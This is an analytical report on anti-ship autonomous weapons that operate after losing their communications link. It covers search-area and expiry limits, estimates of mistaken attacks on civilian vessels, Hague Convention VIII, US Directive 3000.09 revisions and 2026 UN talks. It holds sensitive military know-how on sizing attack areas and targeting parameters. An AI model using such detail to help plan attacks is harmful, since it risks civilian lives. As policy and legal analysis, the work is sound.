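The commander's staff first have to find out what other vessels are in the area. They would combine satellite radar images and reports from patrol aircraft with AIS, the tracking signals ships broadcast, because many fishing vessels don't send them. According to the ICRC, the law requires attackers to use information from all sources reasonably available, and to keep collecting it until launch and, if feasible, during the attack. Old information is of little use because a freighter at 12 knots travels 72 nautical miles in six hours.

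The commander then draws the box to include the destroyers' expected position and exclude shipping lanes, fishing grounds and neutral waters. A 30-knot ship at the centre of a 20-mile box can leave it in 20 minutes, so a box this small suits a 500-knot missile launched from within about 165 miles, or an ambush in a passage the ships have to use.

An area limit also depends on how accurately the weapon can measure its own position. If an enemy jams satellite navigation, an inertial system that drifts one mile an hour could be three miles off after a three-hour flight. To stay inside the 20-mile box despite that error, the weapon would have to search a box only 14 miles across, with about half the area.

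The expiry is the time after which the weapon may no longer attack. A clock can enforce it without a communications link and is hard to jam. The expiry also limits the harm the weapon can do if circumstances change while operators cannot reach it. If two governments agree to a ceasefire, a weapon with ten minutes left is much less dangerous than one with a day left.

The target class might be "destroyers and larger warships". The ICRC prefers such targets because their legal status rarely changes between launch and strike, whereas a civilian vehicle used to transport soldiers is a lawful target only while carrying them. A weapon limited to such targets could not select ferries or militia trawlers for itself, however important they were to an invasion.

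The commander also lists exclusions, such as hospital ships, neutral warships of a similar design and the area around a known merchant ship. The weapon can follow an exclusion based on position more reliably than one based on appearance, but the area around a merchant ship goes out of date as soon as the ship moves.

Once the area, time limit and target description are set, the commander decides whether to launch. Lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says it begins at activation, after which the weapon needs no further human action. On that view, the commander must judge in advance every strike that could follow, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time before the limit expires. After launch, the weapon either strikes a vessel that fits the description or becomes harmless, for example by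 disarming its warhead and diving into the sea.

### Expected mistakes in a 20-mile box

The box covers 400 square miles, so at a density of one civilian vessel per 100 square miles it holds four. That is busier than the Baltic average for moving vessels but less than half the average density of China's coastal waters. If a weapon has a 1 per cent chance of attacking each civilian vessel, the expected number of mistaken attacks is:

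**E = D × A × p × N**

Here D is the number of civilian vessels per square mile, A is the area, p is the chance that a weapon attacks each vessel, and N is the number of weapons. For one weapon, E is 0.01 × 400 × 0.01, or 0.04, which means one mistaken attack in every 25 launches. For fifty weapons, E is 2. A commander might accept the first figure but not the second, although the weapons are equally accurate in both cases. This is a good reason to limit the number of weapons as well as the area.

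The same average of two mistaken attacks can come from very different distributions of errors. If each weapon errs independently, there is only a 13 per cent chance that all fifty avoid attacking any of the four vessels, and the most likely result is one or two mistaken attacks. But fifty weapons running identical software may misidentify the same ship for the same reason. In the extreme case, either all fifty misidentify a given vessel or none do. The average is still two, but there is now a 96 per cent chance of no mistaken attack and a 4 per cent chance that all fifty weapons mistake the same ferry for a destroyer.

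Real weapons would fall between these cases, because they approach from different angles and at different times. Shared errors are rare, so a short series of tests could easily miss them. Adding more weapons with the same software doesn't provide an independent check. A commander could reduce the danger by sending a few weapons at a time, or by mixing types with different sensors and software.

Vessels also enter the box after launch. If they sail in random directions, the number entering each hour is:

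**F = D × v × L / π**

Here v is the vessels' speed and L is the length of the boundary, 80 miles. At 12 knots, about three vessels enter every hour, so after 80 minutes as many have arrived as were there at the start.

| How long the weapons may attack | Civilian vessels in the box at some point | Mistaken attacks, one weapon | Mistaken attacks, fifty weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only at the start | 4 | 0.04 | 2 |
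| 1 hour | 7 | 0.07 | 3 |
| 6 hours | 22 | 0.20 | 10 |
| 24 hours | 77 | 0.54 | 27 |

The table assumes that every weapon can attack only once, examines every vessel and doesn't find a warship first, so the figures for long patrols are pessimistic. Even so, a small box cannot make up for a late expiry, because halving each side cuts the number of vessels inside it at the start to a quarter but only halves the number that enter each hour.

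### What Hague Convention VIII required

Navies faced this problem with contact mines, which explode when any ship touches them, regardless of its owner. In *Mines*, the historian Richard Dunley calls them the original autonomous weapons. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, they sank many warships but also neutral merchant ships, and some broke loose and drifted down the Chinese coast. At the 1907 Hague Peace Conference, the delegation from China, which had been neutral in the war, said mines had killed 500 to 600 Chinese civilians.

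Britain wanted a ban, which Germany and the United States opposed. A narrower British proposal, to outlaw contact mines in the open sea beyond the warring states' own waters, also failed, according to *Naval mines* (2017). The result was a compromise, Hague Convention VIII. Its first article, in the text published by the U.S. State Department, forbids three things:

- unanchored contact mines, unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them;
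- anchored contact mines that remain dangerous after breaking loose;
- torpedoes that remain dangerous after missing their mark.

According to Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014), a summary of a workshop of legal experts, the one-hour limit was meant to give a fleeing warship time to drop mines behind it and escape, and to protect ships that came along later. The hour starts when a person loses control of the mine, so the rule is a close precedent for a weapon that loses its link. In the example box, letting a weapon stay active for an hour after losing its link would expose about three more civilian vessels.

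The torpedo rule deals with weapons that stay dangerous after missing their target. This was the problem in 2006, when a missile that had apparently missed the corvette Hanit hit the Moonlight. The convention doesn't cover missiles, but a boundary a few miles beyond the corvette would probably have spared the Moonlight. A boundary that protected the Atlantic Conveyor would have been much harder to draw, because she was sailing with the warships.

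### Loopholes and record

Much of the rest of the convention is weak. It forbids laying contact mines off an enemy's coast and ports "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping", so a navy can avoid the ban by claiming another purpose. France and Germany rejected even that article. Navies must warn shipowners of danger zones, but only once military needs permit. They must "do their utmost" to make anchored mines harmless within a limited time, which the text does not define. Countries without suitable mines had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", with no deadline.

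The convention also applies only if every country fighting in a war is a party, so it has never strictly applied as a treaty. China, whose civilians had suffered most, did not join until May 1917, according to the list of parties in the Dutch government's *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines* (1907).

The First World War tested the convention within weeks. *The Use of Submarine Mines* (1915) reproduces a British Admiralty statement of August 1914, which accused Germany of scattering mines on trade routes and said the mines did not become harmless as the convention required. The Admiralty was a partisan source, but Dunley also concludes that Germany used mines with little regard for neutrals. In September, Italy protested to Austria after floating mines reportedly destroyed several Italian fishing boats in the Adriatic.

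Britain's restraint did not last either. The Admiralty's statement said that Britain had laid no mines so far, but by October the prime minister, Herbert Asquith, who had called mines "a hellish device", was ordering their use "on a Napoleonic scale". According to Dunley, arms control failed because mines were cheap and effective, and because each navy expected its opponents to use them. He adds that it can be hard to prove who laid a mine. Drifting mines are still a problem. *Use of Naval Mines During an International Armed Conflict* (Pedrozo, 2024) cites reports that navies have found more than 100 of them in the Black Sea since 2022.

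The convention has influenced the law more than this record suggests. Chatham House considers the convention's rules part of customary law, which binds even countries that never signed it. However, *Naval mines* cites a standard collection of war treaties whose editors leave the question open. *Beyond Hague VIII* (Letts, 2014) lists the principles that experts derived from the convention and from custom. One requires a navy to keep some control over its mines or be able to make them safe if it loses that control. This principle is also reasonable for an armed boat that loses its communications link.

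Experts at the workshop made an exception for more advanced mines. According to their summary, a mine able to tell targets apart need not become harmless when it breaks loose, because its owners should have programmed it to attack only lawful targets. That is too lenient if the mine makes mistakes, because with a 1 per cent error rate, the total risk to civilian ships grows as more of them pass.

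Other countries also cannot easily verify a time limit, because they cannot see whether a weapon's software will deactivate it after 20 minutes or after a day. A navy has some reason of its own to set a short limit, since a weapon that stays active may threaten the navy's own ships when they enter the area.

### Declared zones

A navy can try to clear the box of civilian ships by declaring a zone and warning them to stay out. If this kept away 90 per cent of civilian traffic, the example box would hold 0.4 civilian vessels at the start instead of four, and the expected number of mistaken attacks by fifty weapons would fall from 2 to 0.2.

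But a warning doesn't make the ships that remain lawful targets. Under the San Remo Manual, the same law applies inside and outside a zone, and a navy cannot escape its duties by declaring one. Letts explains that Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty with the most detailed rules on protecting civilians, largely doesn't cover attacks on ships at sea. Customary law still requires navies to distinguish civilian from military targets.

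There are practical reasons for keeping that duty. A crew may miss the warning, lose engine power or receive a false position from spoofed satellite navigation. When the Harpoon hit the Jag Vivek, she was in an area that the US Navy said it had closed. A zone could also make mistakes more likely if it encouraged commanders to loosen the software's threshold for a match. If a zone removed 90 per cent of civilian traffic, raising the chance of attacking each remaining civilian vessel from 1 to 10 per cent would cancel the benefit.

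Neutral ships also keep the right to use the sea. Chatham House suggests that a navy laying mines in international waters may have to offer them a safe alternative route. Announcing a small zone shows the enemy where to expect an attack, so a commander planning an ambush will want to delay the warning or declare a much larger zone. Ships then get no warning or face a longer detour.

### Whether approving a box amounts to human control

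The ICRC argues for these limits because the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose or know in advance which ship will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where it will happen. The user must therefore be satisfied in advance that every possible strike would be lawful, which is realistic only if there are few possibilities. ICRC (2022) states that one purpose of the limits is "to enable human judgement and control in relation to a specific attack". ICRC (2026) repeats the limits and calls for a treaty to impose them.

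Critics can object that a commander who approves an area and a target description has not judged the particular ship the weapon finds, and may never learn which ship it was. Evidence that would have changed the decision, such as a crew trying to surrender, may appear only after launch. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that human input at an earlier stage cannot substitute for control while the weapon is in use. The ICRC partly supports this objection. It maintains that advance instructions are not sufficient precautions on their own, because the law also requires attackers to do everything feasible to cancel an attack once they can see that the target is wrong.

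A commander can approve an attack by setting an area, an expiry time and a class of target. How much judgement this involves about a particular ship depends on what the commander knows about the area. Suppose a satellite has just shown one enemy destroyer there and no other vessel, and a missile will arrive in ten minutes. Approving the attack is then very close to choosing that destroyer. If the same commander approves a 24-hour patrol in coastal waters, nobody will have assessed most of the vessels that the weapon encounters.

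A useful test is whether the commander could list everything likely to trigger a strike and defend an attack on each item. The ICRC's condition that no civilians be present is stricter. If vessels are scattered at random, a 400-square-mile box in the open ocean will contain no other vessel about 91 per cent of the time. The figure falls to 2 per cent at the density in the worked example, and to practically zero at the average density of China's coastal waters. The condition would therefore allow some autonomous attacks in the Philippine Sea but almost none near Taiwan, unless war or a declared zone had cleared the traffic.

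A weakness of this reply is that a commander with surveillance good enough to know everything in the box can often identify the destroyer itself and give the weapon its position. The weapon then only has to reacquire that ship. Advance limits are a poor substitute for missing surveillance. They add most when several enemy warships are close together, any of them would be an acceptable target, and nobody can predict which one the weapon will reach.

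These limits are also a poor substitute for a working link. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from taking precautions that another available weapon would allow. If a satellite link, a relay or a fibre-optic cable would let a person check the target, the commander may have to use it. The duty covers only what is feasible, given both military and humanitarian considerations. An attacker whose link the enemy has jammed can easily meet that standard. An attacker who chose radio silence has a weaker case, especially if a one-second transmission would have been enough to request a check.

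Even a well-chosen attack area may not satisfy the ICRC if the weapon's software is unpredictable. The ICRC wants to prohibit weapons whose effects users cannot understand, predict and explain, and it lists weapons that use machine learning among the likely examples. Read literally, this could rule out most modern image recognition. The ICRC is especially worried about software that keeps learning after an attack begins, which designers can prevent by freezing the software before launch. But frozen software can still misjudge a type of vessel that was absent from its training data, and a commander can limit that risk only by knowing which types are in the area.

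## US rules for weapons that lose contact

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designers to build weapons that finish an attack within the time and area their commanders intend. But it does not require a weapon to stop merely because it has lost contact with its operator. The weapon may continue if a person has already chosen the target, or if senior officials have approved it to choose targets itself.

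The directive is an internal policy, not a law, so the department's leaders can rewrite it. They did so in 2023, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered them to do so again.

### The deleted sentence on lost communications

The first version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) had a rule for lost links. It applied to semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, such as a missile carried by a drone boat. If communications were degraded or lost, the weapon must not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. It could still finish attacking a ship the operator had chosen. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the first version, has no such sentence.

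| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost communications | No new targets for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms | No specific rule |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| If the weapon cannot stay within them | Stop, or "seek" operator input | Stop, or "obtain" operator input |
| "Specific target group" | Undefined | A discrete group, not a class or type |
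| Supervised weapons defending uncrewed vessels | Senior review | No senior review |
| Waiver of senior review | Three officials request it together | Any one of four officials can request it |

Even before the sentence was deleted, a weapon could break the rule on lost communications if three senior officials approved it. Suppose a drone attacks only ships that its operator picks while the link works, but hunts for ships by itself after ten minutes without contact. It would have needed that approval in 2012 because its fallback broke the rule. It still needs senior approval under the 2023 text, because one of its modes is meant to be autonomous.

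The two versions differ more on behaviour that nobody intended. If a software fault made a drone attack unselected ships after losing its link, its designers would have failed a specific requirement of the 2012 version. Under the 2023 version, the drone is still semi-autonomous, because that label depends on what the weapon is intended to do, and the fault is only a "failure". The department must reduce the risk of failures to "acceptable levels" while still meeting its military objectives. Testers must also consider realistic enemy countermeasures, which for a drone would surely include jamming. Deleting the 2012 requirement therefore weakened the policy somewhat, but it did not permit semi-autonomous weapons to pick new targets when they lose contact.

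Scharre (2023) annotated the new text for CNAS in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, commenting only on the changes he considered most significant. He did not mention the deleted sentence. Since he led the group that drafted the 2012 version, his omission is some evidence that the deletion was minor, though he may have overlooked it.

### What the time and area limits require

The limit on area was new in 2023. Scharre correctly concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography, but the directive sets no maximum duration or area. In the previous section's example, fifty weapons in the same 20-mile box would be expected to make 3 mistaken attacks in an hour and 27 in a day. Either period could comply if the commander intended it. The officials who approve the weapon must check that its design and planned use account for risks to non-targets,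 but the directive does not specify an acceptable error rate. It assigns a senior official to oversee the setting of minimum standards for risk and reliability.

The change from "seek" to "obtain" matters for a weapon without a link. Read literally, the 2012 wording might have allowed a weapon to request instructions, receive none and continue. The 2023 wording requires the weapon to receive instructions before continuing, so one that cannot finish within its limits and cannot reach its operator has to end the engagement.

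This rule applies only when the weapon can no longer meet its limits. If a drone loses contact when six hours remain before its time limit, it may keep searching until then, provided that officials approved it as an autonomous weapon.

One change in 2023 softened the requirement for testing and training, which now only have to "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons will respect their limits, rather than "ensure" it, as the 2012 rules required.

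### What senior officials review

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice, before formal development and again before it enters service. Three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, decide each time. They have to verify, among other things, that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This phrase appears in both versions, and it does not require a person to approve each target. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* says it does not mean having a human in the loop. Since 2023, officials reviewing a weapon before development have also had to consider human judgment in how its use will be planned and carried out. A commander can therefore exercise the required judgment by choosing the area, time limit and target description before launch. When the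 2023 version came out, Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told Breaking Defense that it did not prohibit any particular weapon.

Training matters more when nobody can correct a weapon after launch. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), operators and commanders must understand the weapon's limitations in realistic conditions, and trained operators must be able to readily understand its controls. For example, a commander needs to know how often the software mistakes ferries for destroyers to make an informed choice about where to send the weapon.

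A weapon that has already passed review needs a new one if its software, mission, targets, operating environment or expected countermeasures change substantially. This should matter for anti-ship weapons because China's coastal waters contain, on average, more than 100 times as many vessels per square mile as the open ocean. Approval to use a drone in the middle of the Philippine Sea should therefore not automatically cover the Taiwan Strait.

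### Homing missiles and the acquisition basket

A homing missile can stay semi-autonomous without a communications link if its crew follows procedures to keep other ships out of the acquisition basket. For a Harpoon, those procedures might include getting a recent position for the target, delaying when the seeker turns on, and routing the missile away from other shipping. A crew that knew the target's position but fired on a bearing alone would not meet this condition.

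The rule allows poor odds in crowded water, and it covers only the moment when the seeker switches on, not any later search. A missile that follows chaff, rejects it and searches again may find ships that were never in the original basket, as may have happened with the Atlantic Conveyor. The broader duty to minimise failures would still apply to that second search.

### Three weapons under the 2023 definitions

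Suppose an officer selects three enemy destroyers that a satellite has just found sailing together, and a bomber launches an LRASM at them. The destroyers form a specific target group, like the flotilla in the directive's example, so the missile is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. It is allowed to choose among the three by itself, even after losing its link. If it hits a freighter instead, the engagement is unintended, but the missile still counts as semi-autonomous.

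This classification also depends on the missile's other modes, because a weapon needs review if it is meant to select targets in any mode, even one the crew does not use on a given day. Outsiders cannot check how the Pentagon applied this rule to LRASM. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the review process for any particular weapon.

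A drone told to attack any destroyer within a set area is autonomous, because a class or type of target is not a specific target group. The directive permits the weapon but requires both reviews. The drone would still be classified as autonomous if an operator could watch and cancel the attack, because the category includes supervised weapons.

The three destroyers in the satellite picture are a specific group if the commander's order allows the drone to attack only those three. If the drone may also attack a fourth that arrives an hour later, the commander has authorised it to attack a type of ship, even if the original three were the only destroyers in the box when the order was given. Scharre considers this definition the most significant clarification in the 2023 text, because people had been confused about how broad a "specific target group" could be.

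A gun that defends an uncrewed vessel by automatically firing at incoming missiles is autonomous, even if an officer ashore supervises it. Such supervised guns have nevertheless been exempt from senior review since 2023. The comparable exemption in 2012 covered only the defence of crewed platforms and installations.

The exemption depends on supervision, and the officer cannot supervise the gun without a link. Under the definition, the system must be designed so that an operator can stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. Because this is a requirement about design, a sudden loss of contact probably does not disqualify the gun. The definition is much harder to apply to a vessel meant to operate for days without a link, as the US Navy would like its new medium vessels to do. A sensible reading would require senior review before the gun could fire on its own during such a voyage,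 though the text does not address this case.

The exemption is also broad. For crewed ships, it covers only local defence against sudden or massed attacks, but Scharre points out that it sets no such condition for uncrewed vessels. The targets must be equipment, not people, but equipment includes vehicles with people inside. An approaching trawler could therefore qualify as a target if the software classifies it as a threat. The port-defence tests described earlier produced false alarms, and an error of that kind could sink a fishing boat rather than just waste ammunition on empty water.

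### Mines, waivers and decisions in wartime

The directive does not apply to mines, and it does not define "mine". The US Navy's former CAPTOR mine sat on a mooring and released a homing torpedo when it detected a submarine. It selected its target without human input, but the policy did not cover it because it was a mine. A boat that chases ships at 40 knots would be hard to describe as a mine, but an anchored container that launches a drone at a passing destroyer would be a closer case. Its developers would have a reason to call it a mine, because the directive would then not apply.

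In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. Scharre notes that the 2012 text required the eligible officials to request a waiver together, while the 2023 text lets any one of them request it. The new version also drops the statement that a waiver cannot cover the legal review. A separate paragraph still requires that review, so the change probably did not remove the duty entirely. A waiver does not lift the time and area limits, because it covers only the approval process.

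*Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the secretary of defense to notify Congress of waivers. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, reproduces the provision.

Commanders need specific approval to use or modify a semi-autonomous weapon so that it works as an autonomous one. If China disabled the satellite links in the first week of a war, an admiral who wanted to reprogram missiles to attack any destroyer they found would still need that approval. In practice, the safeguard would depend on how quickly and how well officials in Washington reviewed the change or decided whether to waive the review.

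### Targeting doctrine and the revision ordered in 2026

The US military has a separate doctrine on how it chooses targets. The Pentagon approved a new version in April 2026 without publishing it. Bloomberg reported, in an article republished by NDTV, that a chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

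The quoted passage gives the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI as reasons, not lost communications. The first proposal would depend on communications, since a person cannot monitor a distant weapon without a link. The doctrine is good evidence that planners take full autonomy seriously, but it does not replace the approvals in Directive 3000.09. The doctrine also warns of moral and legal dilemmas and of relying too heavily on AI without human oversight.

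A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human was always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI did not select or strike targets autonomously. Even if this accurately describes current practice, Directive 3000.09 does not require the practice to continue.

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews. It calls for faster adoption of AI and contains nothing specific on lost links.

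Its definition of control could still matter. AI systems must be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor what a system does and take corrective action as needed. A missile that has lost contact does not meet this standard if people must be able to monitor and correct it during the flight. It could meet the standard if limits set before launch and software corrections between missions were enough. The revised directive would need to specify which reading applies.

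Senator Ruben Gallego warned about the pace of the revision in a letter to Secretary Pete Hegseth, asking how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it fielded weapons faster, shortened testing or limited human judgment (Gallego, 2026). Five days after the memorandum, a Senate committee approved a defence bill with its own framework for autonomous weapons. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes it as emphasising human judgment while largely endorsing lethal autonomous weapons.

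CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for a broader change, extending the definition beyond the drone or missile to the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. This would close a possible gap where software ashore proposes a ship as a target and an officer approves it with little scrutiny. The missile still counts as semi-autonomous in that case because an operator selected its target.

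None of the sources cited here, the latest from December 2026, mentions the Pentagon issuing the revised directive. The 2023 text is therefore the latest known version, and there is no public basis for saying how a new one would treat lost links. The Pentagon might have issued a revision without publicity. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law requires it to notify the defence committees of changes within 30 days, but it could do so without publishing the text.

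The Pentagon is planning an organisation to field many more uncrewed weapons. Hegseth announced it on 30 September as the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). A Pentagon memo of 30 November set a target of starting initial operations by 1 October 2027 (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress must authorise the command, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if lawmakers did not pass legislation.

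The new command's approved mission is to build and sustain affordable uncrewed forces, and nothing in the reported plan changes who may select a target. It would have to follow Directive 3000.09 like any other command. But Hegseth also wants it to have powers like those of a military service, which could include buying its own weapons. The 2023 directive lists the services, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command as the bodies that must submit autonomous weapons for review. If the new command starts buying weapons, the Pentagon will need to add it to that list.

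## What communications denial means for arms control

Directive 3000.09 binds only the Pentagon. Rules that also bound China and Russia would need a treaty. Governments have discussed one in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols restrict mines, blinding lasers and other weapons. Many proposals there would require a person to be able to intervene in an attack or switch the weapon off, which is impossible with a missile that has lost its communications link. Negotiators could ban such weapons or accept limits set before launch instead, but so far they have mostly chosen wording that could be read either way.

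### The elements agreed in September 2026

In September 2026 the UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopted a non-binding set of elements for a possible instrument. Its *Rolling text*, a draft from December 2025, covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if an operator has set the parameters of the targets.

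On the last evening, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, read out how the group understood the final definition. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the definition depends on what a system can do, and the group rejected proposals based on the system's purpose. He also distinguished a formation that the attackers themselves have identified from a class of targets from which the weapon chooses.

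That is close to the Pentagon's distinction between a particular flotilla and "any destroyer". The two definitions could differ over a missile whose software can hunt any destroyer, even though its developers never intended that use. US policy would call the missile semi-autonomous, while a definition based on capability might count it as autonomous.

The table shows how the draft's main measures apply to a weapon that hunts destroyers in a set area without contact after launch. The draft wording is from December 2025, and the group changed parts of it before adoption.

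| Measure in the draft | Whether a weapon out of contact can meet it |
|---|---|
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Yes, if decisions before launch count as control |
| A human assessment of legal obligations | For the area and the class of ship, but not for the ship the weapon finds |
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Yes, if it navigates accurately and its clock works |
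| Timely deactivation "and/or" self-destruction or self-deactivation | Only if the alternative is enough |
| No significant change to the mission by the system itself | Yes, if developers freeze the software |
| Effects that people can anticipate and limit | Plausibly in the open ocean, much less so in crowded water |

If the deactivation measure says "or", a missile that destroys itself after 20 minutes complies even though nobody could have stopped it after five. If it says "and", the missile also needs a working link. Turkey stated for the record that evening that references to control should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. A navy that shares this view could endorse the elements and still deploy the weapon in the table.

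The adopted text is weaker on predictability than the earlier draft. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a July version that required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the final version removes those terms, along with references to design and development, after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. A later summary by in den Bosch mentions a milder requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. Predictability matters more for a weapon without a communications link, because nobody can correct it when it does something unexpected. A reliability requirement would at least have given other governments grounds to ask how often a seeker mistakes civilian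 ships for warships.

The group also deleted a paragraph against states making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, the chair explains that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties.

The limit on target types may be the most important one for ships. The July draft dropped an earlier restriction to targets that are military by nature. The ICRC asked the group to restore it, and named warships among the targets the restriction would allow. Without it, a navy could program a weapon to attack vehicle ferries as a class, whatever each one was carrying.

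### Whether a commander can finish the legal checks before launch

Even a generous reading of "control" leaves a legal difficulty, because attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari divides that duty into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one assessed. All four can be complete before launch if a person picks a particular destroyer, but if the weapon picks the target, the last task can't be done until the weapon has found one.

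Sari disagrees with the ICRC, which wants people to make every legal judgement by the time they activate the weapon. He argues that this position implies that every autonomous weapon is unlawful, which the ICRC does not claim. His objection is strong for a long patrol through shipping traffic, but weaker when the commander knows that an enemy destroyer is the only ship in the area.

He offers three remedies. The weapon could return the decision to a person, which is impossible once the link is lost. It could make the legal judgements itself, but he says current systems are widely thought incapable of weighing civilian harm against military advantage. Or it could abort any attack that would require a judgement it cannot make.

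Requiring weapons to break off some attacks may reduce their usefulness less at sea than on land. One possible rule is that a weapon must not attack if it detects another vessel within one nautical mile of its target. If vessels were scattered at random at their average density in China's coastal waters, the weapon could still attack 84 to 92 per cent of the time. With a three-mile rule, it could attack 21 to 47 per cent of the time. Escorts would complicate the rule, and an enemy could exploit it by keeping fishing boats close to its warships. The rule also would not protect a lone ferry that the software had mistaken for a warship.

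### The November review conference and national positions

The convention's parties met from 16 November until early on 21 November to decide what to do with the elements. They gave the experts a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument, and the group is to recommend in 2028 whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop" instead. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block one.

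The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the push for binding rules, according to a Reuters report carried by Khaama Press. The US government favours national guidelines and sought flexibility on human judgement even in the non-binding text, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Since its policy already permits weapons that select targets without contact with an operator, it has little to gain from a stricter rule unless China accepts one too.

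Russia's position leaves even more to each government. At a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate said there was no convincing case for new restrictions and that states should choose their own forms of human control. China's delegate welcomed the experts' report and supported further rules within the convention, on a mandate acceptable to all, but the statement did not commit China to a binding treaty.

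Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal treaty negotiations, and around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. Austria had warned that another mandate only to deliberate would settle nothing. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners had asked for a protocol within a year. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua counts Ukraine among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, which is notable because few countries have lost more drones to jamming.

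The ICRC wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest. It also called on governments to act on a resolution that 163 states had backed in a General Assembly committee in October, asking for negotiations on an instrument. The General Assembly is the obvious alternative forum because no country can veto its resolutions. A treaty negotiated there could still fail to bind the navies most likely to fight in the western Pacific, since no state has to join it.

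### China's "impossibility of termination"

In a 2018 paper to the expert group, China listed five features of the weapons it had in mind: they are lethal, involve no human control during the whole task, cannot be terminated once started, have indiscriminate effects, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The third feature seems to fit weapons that are out of contact. China said then that it favoured a ban on using weapons with these features, but not on developing them. The Congressional Research Service (2020) therefore listed China separately from both supporters and opponents of a pre-emptive ban.

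On a strict reading, termination is impossible whenever no person can stop the weapon. That would describe the basic Harpoon, which has no data link, and any newer missile once an enemy has jammed its link. On a looser reading, a self-destruct timer counts as a means of termination, so almost no missile meets the criterion. If the test is how the weapon was designed, a missile with a link still counts as terminable even while Chinese jammers prevent anyone from stopping it.

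A weapon falls under China's definition only if it has all five features. A missile with fixed software and a library of enemy destroyers does not learn in flight, and its owner would deny that its effects are indiscriminate. The definition would therefore cover few anti-ship weapons, if any. The termination criterion would have more effect as a separate rule requiring every weapon to have a dependable way to end its attack.

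### What another navy could check

Two identical missiles can carry different targeting instructions. One might have the position and radar signature of a particular destroyer, and the other a search area and an instruction to attack any destroyer. An inspector who opened both would find the same seeker, warhead and engine. Only the mission file differs, and the crew can replace it after the inspector leaves. Treaties that limit nuclear launchers are easier to check because a launcher is large and inspectors can count it.

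The definition of an autonomous weapon also makes inspection harder. In its *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), the United States explained that its definitions depend on whether people can rely on a weapon to select and engage targets, not on how sophisticated its reasoning is. An inspector cannot see what a crew relies on a weapon to do. Reading the software would reveal more, but it would also show an enemy how to build a convincing decoy. Turkey insisted in September that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data.

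Other navies could still check a few things from outside, and governments could declare others.

| Measure | What others could check | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Test practice | Whether trials include civilian ships near the target, if observers attend | Error rates, and later changes to the software |
| Expiry devices | Whether sample timers disarm a warhead | The settings on weapons in wartime |
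| Target classes | Whether strikes match the declared classes | The target library in each weapon |
| Lost-link defaults | What a weapon does in a demonstration when its link is cut | Whether wartime software does the same |
| Incident reports | Whether a report agrees with wreckage, radar tracks and witnesses | What the seeker detected |

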